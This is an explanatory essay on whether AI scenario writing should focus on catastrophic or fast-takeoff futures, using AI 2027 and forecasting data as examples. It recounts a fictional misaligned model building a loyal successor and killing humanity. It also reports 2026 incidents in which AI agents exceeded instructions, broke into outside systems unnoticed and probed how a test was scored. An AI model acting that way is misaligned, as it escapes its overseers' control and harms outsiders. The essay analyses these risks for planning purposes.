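# Should AI scenario writing concentrate on extreme futures?

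## What does it mean to concentrate on extreme AI futures?

An artificial intelligence (AI) scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go. The writer starts from the present and narrates what companies, governments and AI systems do next, often month by month, and may or may not say how likely the whole story is. Many of the best-known scenarios end in catastrophe, such as human extinction, or describe AI going from roughly human-level to far more capable than any person within a year or so. A future counts as extreme if it contains a catastrophe, a very fast advance like this, or both. This definition does not depend on likelihood, and people who work on AI disagree about whether extreme futures are unlikely.

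Some people think writers should concentrate on extreme futures because present actions matter most in those futures. Others think this emphasis misleads readers about how likely such futures are and draws planning away from more likely ones.

### An example: AI 2027

A widely read scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published on April 3, 2025. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He had meant his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, to run all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for human-level machine intelligence), but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, he recalls in an introduction that a user named Manuel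 reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to produce the sequel.

Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was a student at Harvard. Alexander, a blogger, describes himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as a part-time volunteer. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Lifland says that Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

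The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025 OpenBrain and its competitors sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. The agents impress in demonstrations but often fail at ordinary work. OpenBrain then uses its models for AI research, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors track the effect with a "progress multiplier". The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as its human researchers alone would make in a week and a half. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a system that does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run 200,000 copies. The multiplier rises only to 4, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research limit progress. It reaches 10 in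 June and about 50 in September, by which time the AI systems do the research better than any human and are designing their own successors. In December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI system, and from then on DeepCent is never more than a few months behind. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues its own goals instead of those its developers tried to give it. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of people from the company and the government must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches depending on their decision.

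In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. Governments hand more of their work to the successor, robot factories multiply, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models whose reasoning researchers can read. The United States and China reach a treaty, and humans survive into a rich and peaceful 2030. But superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

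A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a year or two. Lifland measures takeoff from the full automation of coding, and by that measure it lasts nine months in the race ending and thirteen in the slowdown ending. So the slowdown ending, the hopeful one, is also an extreme future, even though nothing catastrophic happens in it.

The scenario found a large audience. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, by the AI Futures Project's own count in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and 166,000 watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Not every visitor will have read the text, which is about seventy pages long. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' July 2026 article *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

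### Scenarios, forecasts and the likeliest year

A forecast states how likely something is. It can be a single probability or a distribution that divides 100% among the possible outcomes. A scenario picks one path through those outcomes and describes it in detail. *AI 2027* has some of both, since it tells a story but also aimed at accurate prediction and was published with numerical forecasts. The press used both terms, as when The Star wrote "forecast" in its headline and "a detailed fictional scenario" in its text.

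The difference matters because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it. The whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true, even though each step is likely. Lifland describes this on AXRP as a trade-off, because specific claims are less often true than vague ones but give people something to argue with and build on. His example is the goals of the AI systems in his team's scenario. The team settled on one hypothesis about those goals because they had to write something, and he recalls giving it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

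One might think the cure is to write down the most likely event at each point. Lifland explains why that fails. Say that each month has a 3% chance of bringing some wild surprise. The likeliest thing in any given month is that no surprise comes, so a writer who always picks the likeliest thing will write a story without surprises. Yet over 24 months the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, about 52%. The story would be too tame, and he thinks *AI 2027* probably erred in that direction. (Plenty of its readers would be surprised to hear it.)

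Dates raise a further difficulty. The mode of a distribution is its single most likely outcome, here the likeliest year. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. In ordinary conversation people slide between the two, but they can lie years apart, as in this invented forecast of when superintelligence will arrive:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
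|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 14% | 19% |
| 2028 | 12% | 31% |
| 2029 | 10% | 41% |
| 2030 | 8% | 49% |
| 2031 | 6% | 55% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2031. Someone with these beliefs can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is an 81% chance that superintelligence comes later or not at all. The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution is lopsided, with very little room for an arrival before 2027 and decades of room for delay.

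In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors write that the scenario shows "something like our mode" and that their median dates for AGI are somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a similar note near the top of the page to prevent misunderstandings. When they began writing, the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median. His median moved later before publication, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting, so they kept the original year. The speed of the takeoff, by contrast, was roughly the team's median guess, though they thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

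The last term, "tail", means the low-probability end of a particular forecaster's or group's distribution. In the table above, an arrival in 2026 is in the tail. For a forecaster whose median is 2070, so is an arrival in 2027. Unlike "extreme", which describes what happens in a future, "tail" describes how likely somebody thinks that future is, so the same events can be near the middle of one person's expectations and far out in another's.

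### Three shares

When people argue over whether writers give too much room to extreme futures, they are often comparing different quantities. Three are worth keeping apart.

Extreme futures' share of the scenarios is the fraction of written scenarios that describe them. Their share of the probability is the chance that the actual future will be extreme, which depends on who is judging. Their share of the stakes is based on how much present decisions matter in each kind of future. This is the estimated gain in that future if people decide well now instead of badly, multiplied by the chance of that future. Extreme futures' share of the stakes is their fraction of the total across all futures.

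Suppose a government adviser has ten scenarios, eight of them extreme. She thinks the future has a 20% chance of being extreme, and that good decisions now would gain 12 units of whatever she cares about if it is and 2 units if it isn't. The expected gain is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 units from extreme futures and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units from the others, so extreme futures account for 2.4 of the 4 units at stake, or 60%.

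| | Extreme futures | Other futures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the scenarios | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the probability | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the stakes | 60% | 40% |

Extreme futures are overrepresented on the adviser's desk because their share of the scenarios exceeds their share of the probability. Someone who defends the concentration can grant this and reply that the share of the scenarios should follow the share of the stakes. Repeating that catastrophe is improbable doesn't answer this argument. But on the adviser's numbers, it justifies only about six extreme scenarios in ten, and she has eight.

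Severity alone does not determine the stakes either. However terrible a catastrophe is, it adds nothing to the stakes if nothing anyone does now would change how it goes, because the gain from deciding well is then zero.

One can also deny that extreme futures are overrepresented. A forecaster who gives them a 70% chance will consider seven extreme scenarios in ten proportionate, whatever the stakes. This is closer to how Kokotajlo and his co-authors present *AI 2027*, which they call their best guess. The two defences are easy to confuse, but evidence that fast takeoff is improbable would defeat the argument from proportion and might not affect the argument from stakes.

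The share of scenarios that are extreme depends on what one counts. Both endings of *AI 2027* contain a fast takeoff, but only one contains a catastrophe, so how it is counted depends on which feature one considers extreme. If one counts texts rather than readers, a scenario with two hundred visitors counts as much as one with a million. Some scenarios are also variations on earlier ones. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) replaces the dominant company of *AI 2027* with three close competitors, two of them just one month behind the leader as 2027 begins. That is an important change to the politics of the story, but it adds a scenario to the count without adding a world in which AI advances slowly.

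### The case for concentration, and two objections

The case for concentrating on extreme futures rests on the stakes. If AI advances slowly, governments and companies will meet its problems a few at a time and can correct some of their mistakes. If it advances as it does in *AI 2027*, they will have only months and will have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand, and nobody could recover from a catastrophe that kills everyone. An hour spent thinking about such futures may therefore change more than an hour spent on likelier ones, even after a discount for their lower odds. Defenders add that very few people do this thinking. Kokotajlo complained on the Lawfare podcast that not enough people think about superintelligence, and that very few of those who do use concrete stories. Lifland finds that people who talk about an AI takeover rarely work out what one would look like. *AI 2027*,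 which he co-wrote, compares its attempt to the American military's war games over Taiwan, which it considers valuable although nobody can say how such a war would go.

Critics object that such stories distort readers' estimates of what is likely. Someone who has read a month-by-month story about a company that starts with clumsy assistants and ends with human extinction can picture that outcome in detail. They may mistake the ease of picturing it for a sign that it is likely, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If most of the scenarios they read are extreme, they have no equally vivid picture of a slow and muddled decade for comparison. Lifland counts this same vividness among the advantages of scenarios, because they make a future feel more pressing or real than an abstract argument does.

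The other objection, crowding out, would hold even if every reader judged the probabilities correctly. Attention, money and planning staff are limited, so concentrating on one set of futures leaves less for others. A small country's AI office that spends its year preparing for a runaway superintelligence can't spend that year on voice-cloning fraud, or on what happens to junior clerks when software does half their work. The critics think these are the problems the office is most likely to face.

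## Are catastrophe and fast takeoff actually unlikely?

Whether extreme futures are overrepresented among the scenarios depends on whose forecast one uses. The government adviser with eight extreme scenarios in ten put the chance of an extreme future at 20%, so by her own estimate she has four times too many. A colleague who put it at 2% would say she has forty times too many, and one who put it at 80% would say she has about the right number. The main forecasters disagree enough that someone could defend any of these conclusions.

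They are also often answering different questions: when AI will match human experts, how quickly it will then become superintelligent, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. AI could reach human level in 2027 and improve slowly for fifteen years, or reach it in 2050 and be superintelligent within six months, and either could end well. News coverage tends to blur these questions. When the AI Futures Project updated its arrival dates in the winter of 2025–26, the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this and several similar articles had compared its old mode with its new median, which made the delay look larger than it was.

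### When advanced AI might arrive

The same post gives the history of the two lead forecasters' median dates for AGI. They use "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
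| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, in August his most likely year for AGI was 2028, and he gave a 23% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027.

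Then, on November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It defined this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

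A report from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, changed their minds most. METR spent eleven weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in their model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team.

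They derived new dates for a superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. The team also looked at only those simulated futures from its existing model that showed the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the median date in those was February 2027.

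That last date deserves less trust than the others because it comes from a small fraction of the runs of a model whose predictions had just proved badly wrong, and the team says it reached no strong conclusion about the cause of the error. The trend extensions are simpler, but they rely heavily on data from one company. METR treated the employees' informal polls, in which people claimed to work up to twelve times faster, as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

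METR's own estimate is shaky too. The benchmark index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the new pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low, if automating more of the research speeds things up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to settle whether the estimate is too high or too low.

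The November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 60% on that assumption, and the chance of a slowdown that would prevent it at 30%. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The assumption could well fail. By October the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both urged a slowdown, and OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most advanced models, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

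Even people who take the METR report seriously disagree about it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, summarises the most recent large survey of AI researchers, which gave much later dates. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to adopt the machines. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey dates from 2023, so it can't reflect anything in the table above from 2024 onwards. But definitions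 and old data don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### How fast the takeoff might be

Even if advanced AI arrives early, the takeoff that follows could be fast or slow. The AI Futures Project thinks forecasting takeoff is at least as important as forecasting arrival, and complains that takeoff gets far less attention.

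The November figures suggest a fast takeoff. The team thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely at some point in 2027 and gives AI that can do all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which implies that the step between them would often take less than a year. Superintelligence would still be some distance off. A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and his co-authors also use, puts it about a year away, but only if AI can drive runaway software improvement without waiting for more chips. People who doubt a fast takeoff mostly doubt that AI can do this.

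METR's finding is only indirect evidence about a fast takeoff. In a fast takeoff, research keeps accelerating because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. If AI research instead ran at a constant twice its old speed, each milestone would arrive in half the time, but there would be no fast takeoff. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But it has no confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, Infobae reports. Anthropic's researchers still use their models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

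A takeoff could also be slower than the one in *AI 2027* and still count as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by Lifland and Kokotajlo in February 2026, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at that rate, the takeoff the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A takeoff of about a year and a half is still well within the usual meaning of "fast". So evidence that progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted doesn't show that the kind of future it describes is unlikely.

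### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates for catastrophe are much lower, at least from forecasting panels. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks experts and experienced forecasters for numerical predictions and later checks their accuracy. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that FRI's experts give a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. According to Insider.gr's account of a Bloomberg article, FRI asked them in late spring 2026 about the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

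In September FRI also began publishing forecasts made by AI. Each week, several leading models search the web and each submit a probability with a short rationale. Tim Harford, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, reports that they put the chance of AI killing a billion or so people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but nobody has yet shown that this skill extends to more unusual questions.

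Individuals in the field often give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. By Mowshowitz's account, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. A takeover need not mean extinction, though, and people use humanity "losing control" to mean anything from everyone's death to a gradual loss of influence.

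In a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, the estimates were even higher, but the definition of catastrophe was looser. It included any harm involving, for example, more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms and civil rights, or financial losses above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such harm by 2030 if things continue as they are.

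| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's expert panel | AI-related deaths of at least 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| FRI's AI models, as Harford reports | AI kills about a billion people | Under 0.5% by 2030, under 5% by 2050 |
| Evan Hubinger, as Harford reports | AI kills everyone | Over 10% within a decade |
| 272 experts, as Qazinform reports | Harm from AI systems' dangerous capabilities, on the looser definition | 21.5% by 2030 |

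The first and last rows differ about seventyfold for the same year. Some of that gap must come from the definition and some from who answered, but we can't separate the two using these figures. Arguably, none of these numbers should guide policy, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* contends.

Still, these estimates support the complaint that scenarios overrepresent catastrophe better than the complaint that they overrepresent fast takeoff. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. FRI's numbers put the chance of that kind of future well under 1%, so even one such scenario in ten would be far too many. Someone who agrees with Hubinger would think one in ten about right for stories set in the coming decade. On fast takeoff, Lifland's team and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in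 2027 is above or below 50%, and Mowshowitz expects far more capable systems to follow quickly once one exists.

### Why a typical future still makes an improbable story

*AI 2027* is set near the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, not in the tail of their forecast, and other forecasters who followed AI closely had similar views in April 2025. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that AGI forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold then peaked around the end of 2027, with medians in 2031. For someone who shared the 2023 survey's median of 2047, 2027 would have been two decades early.

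None of this makes the story itself likely. If you toss a fair coin a hundred times, the exact sequence you get had about one chance in 10³⁰ of coming up, but there was a 96% chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads. A detailed scenario is like the sequence, and its outline ("superintelligence by 2028, after AI takes over AI research") is like the range. Critics are right that every detail of a scenario is improbable, but the same would be true of a detailed account of a slow and uneventful decade. It is more useful to ask how likely the outline is, and experiments can test whether readers do.

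Harms's subtler objection is that the story is "unrealistically smooth". He understands its method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, and he compares the result to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine it going to plan. Real years contain tariffs on computer chips, wars, criminal chief executives and sudden legislation. Adding a couple of such shocks would make the story more realistic in its general character, but less likely to come true exactly as written, because those particular shocks probably won't happen.

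Lifland's point about months without surprises works the same way. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, yet a typical sequence has about forty tails. A story built from the most likely event at every step is like the hundred heads, because it leaves out the surprises that a typical future would contain.

The missing shocks matter for the date because they don't cancel out. Harms argues that shocks such as a hardware breakthrough can't speed AI up as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which will most likely take two months but takes four on average, because a few stages go badly wrong. A writer who assumes the most likely length for every stage will predict twenty months, but the project will probably take closer to forty.

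This is how Harms can think that humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the likeliest single story, but in about 2030 or 2031 in the median one. He predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and find it too fast. Lifland told AXRP that he tried to avoid a story with too few surprises, and that the team wrote what it thought most likely on large questions, such as misalignment and how far governments get involved. So the method was less mechanical than Harms suggests, but he is right that the story lacks shocks.

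### Have experts underestimated progress?

If experts keep underestimating AI, their low probabilities for extreme futures are probably too low as well. A fair amount of evidence suggests that they do. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier, and the median for the full automation of labour moved forty-eight years earlier. Most recently, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

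But forecasters have erred in both directions. The people with some of the shortest timelines were too aggressive in 2025, when Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo's preliminary estimate was that, by July 2026, progress on measurable predictions had run at only about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Four months later, the same team calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario doesn't reach for another five months. The two findings are compatible, since the earlier one averages many predictions and the later one concerns a single quantity at a single company. They show how much the verdict on a forecast depends on what one chooses to grade.

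A run of revisions in one direction also doesn't prove that the next will go the same way. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier soon should move them now. Nobody can yet check the forecasts that matter most, because AGI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses.

The record of underestimating AI progress is therefore a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI will advance slowly. It is a weaker reason to expect a fast takeoff, and an even weaker reason to expect catastrophe. Someone who expected AI to take longer to solve hard mathematics problems than it did may still be right about whether it will kill a tenth of humanity. Whether it does depends on what the systems try to do, what defences people build, and how governments respond, and test scores are weak evidence about all three.

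### What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 bear more directly on catastrophe. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Insider.gr reports that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. The Harvard Gazette reports that AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of company and government systems in Australia and the United States in 2026.

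These incidents provide real examples of some steps in the argument for catastrophe that used to rest mostly on theory. AI agents will sometimes exceed their instructions in ways that harm outsiders, they can cooperate in large numbers while doing it, and their developers may not notice at first. Someone who thought all of that far-fetched should now think catastrophe is more likely.

The later steps have no such support. A catastrophe of the kind in *AI 2027* requires systems that pursue their own goals for years, keep running when people try to shut them down, and can kill on an enormous scale. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That is alarming in its way, but far from a plan to seize power.

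How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on how surprising they would be in a world that isn't heading for one. Suppose she starts at 2% and thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world that is heading for catastrophe. Her odds go from 1 in 49 to 2 in 49, and her probability rises to about 4%. If she thinks careless testing would have produced the incidents in almost any world, her estimate should hardly change. The incidents can also affect the risk itself, which complicates the calculation. They could make the world safer by frightening companies into pausing and governments into regulating.

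FRI's experts gave their 0.3% and 2% estimates before the Hugging Face attack, so those numbers may be out of date. The AI models' forecasts came after the attack, and their probability of a billion deaths by 2030 was still below half a percent.

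## Why might extreme futures matter most for present decisions?

A forecaster can put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and still spend most of her working week on it without being inconsistent. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He credits Mary Phuong with separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the cases in which they do. Forecasts help answer the first question, but the defence of extreme scenarios is mostly about the second.

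That defence combines four arguments: the losses in extreme futures are vast; there is little chance to respond in time or recover afterwards; few people plan for such futures, whereas governments and companies plan for ordinary ones anyway; and preparations for hard cases often help in easier ones. People tend to make several of these arguments together, but any one could fail while the others hold.

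### How much attention does a future deserve?

Call a possible future *s*. A planner should give it attention in proportion to

p(s) × [u(best action for s, in s) − u(current plan, in s)]

Here p(s) is the probability of future *s*, and u is how well things turn out in it by the planner's standards. The bracket is what better planning would gain if *s* happened. This is the earlier measure of stakes with the current plan as its baseline, and a catastrophe that nobody can affect still scores zero. The current plan includes whatever people would do later without further thought today.

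Suppose an ordinary future has a 90% chance, and planning for it would save 2 units, for an expected gain of 0.90 × 2 = 1.8. The other 10% is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 1,000 units unless planning prevents it. If planning would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred, the expected gain is 0.10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.0, and the ordinary future deserves more attention. If it would prevent one in twenty, the gain is 5.0, and the catastrophe deserves nearly three times as much attention as the ordinary future. The expected gains are equal when planning prevents 1.8% of the catastrophes, which would lower the overall chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.82%.

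That is a low bar, and defenders can reasonably say that a serious effort ought to clear it. But nobody could measure a change that small, so the planner has to rely on arguments about what her work would do. The bar also rises quickly as the catastrophe becomes less likely. With the same costs and savings, it looks like this:

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of catastrophes that planning must prevent to break even |
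|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 0.3% | 66% |

The last two rows use the Forecasting Research Institute experts' estimates for 2050 and 2030. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.3%, planning would have to prevent two in three catastrophes to justify focusing on extreme futures. The choice of focus therefore depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, so someone defending a focus on extreme futures can't entirely set the forecasts aside.

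Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret can favour a plan with a lower expected gain, because it ignores how likely each future is. Suppose planning prevents one catastrophe in a hundred. A planner who prepares only for the ordinary future misses an average of 10 units if the dangerous one occurs, while one who prepares only for the catastrophe misses 2 if the future is ordinary. Preparing for the catastrophe therefore keeps the largest possible regret small. But the ordinary future is nine times as likely, so preparing for it has an expected gain of 1.8, compared with 1.0 for preparing for the catastrophe. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 podcast interview with the philosopher, lists choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of maximising impact among the common errors.

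### High stakes and low leverage

Sarma and colleagues describe a common version of the argument from stakes, that preparing too little for near-term AGI would do more harm than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If the government prepares and AGI arrives in 2050, it will have hired technical experts and built monitoring systems somewhat early. However, they note that overpreparing also does harm that is hard to see. Badly designed early rules can favour large companies over small ones, hamper the defensive use of AI, and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure because the research never happened. They also warn that people can use the asymmetry to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

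The worst futures may also be the hardest to affect. Shlegeris imagines that humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research advances. On such a curve, the benefit of a little more research is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of catastrophe. This product is 0.25 when P is 50%, and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. So the same work does roughly 25 times as much good when catastrophe is as likely as not as it does when catastrophe is almost certain or very unlikely.

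Consider a researcher who doesn't know how hard the alignment problem is:

| Difficulty | Chance that the problem is this hard | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Relative value of a little more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| Middling | 20% | 50% | 0.050 |
| Nearly hopeless | 10% | 99% | 0.001 |

Her overall chance of catastrophe is about 21%. The nearly hopeless world accounts for almost half of that chance but only about 2% of the value of her work. She should concentrate on the middling world, which is worse than she expects but far from the worst she can imagine.

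Shlegeris concludes that people who put the chance of catastrophe below 50% have a reason to aim at worlds worse than they expect, while people who put it above 50% should aim at worlds better than they expect, because their efforts are more likely to work there. Some of the most pessimistic writers take a different view. The conclusion assumes the S-shaped curve, but any curve on which doomed worlds are hard to save will give a similar result.

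The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* presented the same difficulty. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write an ending in which humans would survive even if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. This suggests that planning may help in only a narrow range of very fast futures. It could also mean that the most valuable planning is work that would make such assumptions realistic, such as early work on a treaty.

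### When vast losses swamp everything else

The example's figure of 1,000 units for the loss from a catastrophe was arbitrary. If the loss were a billion units, planning would need to prevent only one catastrophe in about 56 million to break even. The ordinary future would then have almost no effect on the planner's calculation, even though she had learned nothing new about AI.

Economists studying climate change have met an extreme form of this problem. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which concerns how much consumption people should give up now to gain one certain extra unit in the future. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, a standard utility function values the extra unit at C^(−η), ignoring any discount for time, where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption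 falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. The amount people should give up now is the average of these values, weighted by probability.

The trouble comes from not knowing how widely outcomes vary. Someone who estimates the spread from limited data has to allow some chance that it is much wider than the data suggest. As a result, the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls too slowly to offset their rising weight. Suppose that it falls with the fourth power of the number of tenfold drops in consumption:

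| Fall in consumption | Relative probability | Value of an extra unit | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1/10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| To 1/100 | 1/16 | 10,000 | 625 |
| To 1/1,000 | 1/81 | 1,000,000 | about 12,300 |
| To 1/10,000 | 1/256 | 100,000,000 | about 390,600 |

The contributions keep growing, so the average has no limit. A modeller can make it finite by assuming that consumption never falls below some floor, which the textbook labels D, for "death". But the average then grows without limit as D approaches zero, so the result depends mostly on the modeller's choice of D and little on the climate.

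Estimates of how bad extinction would be have a similar weakness. Counting only the people alive today gives about eight billion deaths, while counting everyone who might ever have lived gives a number many orders of magnitude larger. The choice of whom to count can matter more than every fact about AI. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of vast value override everything else.

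The ways of avoiding fanaticism have their own problems. A planner could cap how much any loss counts, but then she has to accept that beyond some point further deaths hardly matter. She could instead ignore all probabilities below, say, 2%. But Shlegeris suggests there may be a hundred ways for AI to end in disaster that are about as plausible as a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data and poisoning the data. If each had an independent 1% chance, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one happening, and the planner would have ignored them all.

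I think the more practical difficulty is the sign of the effect.

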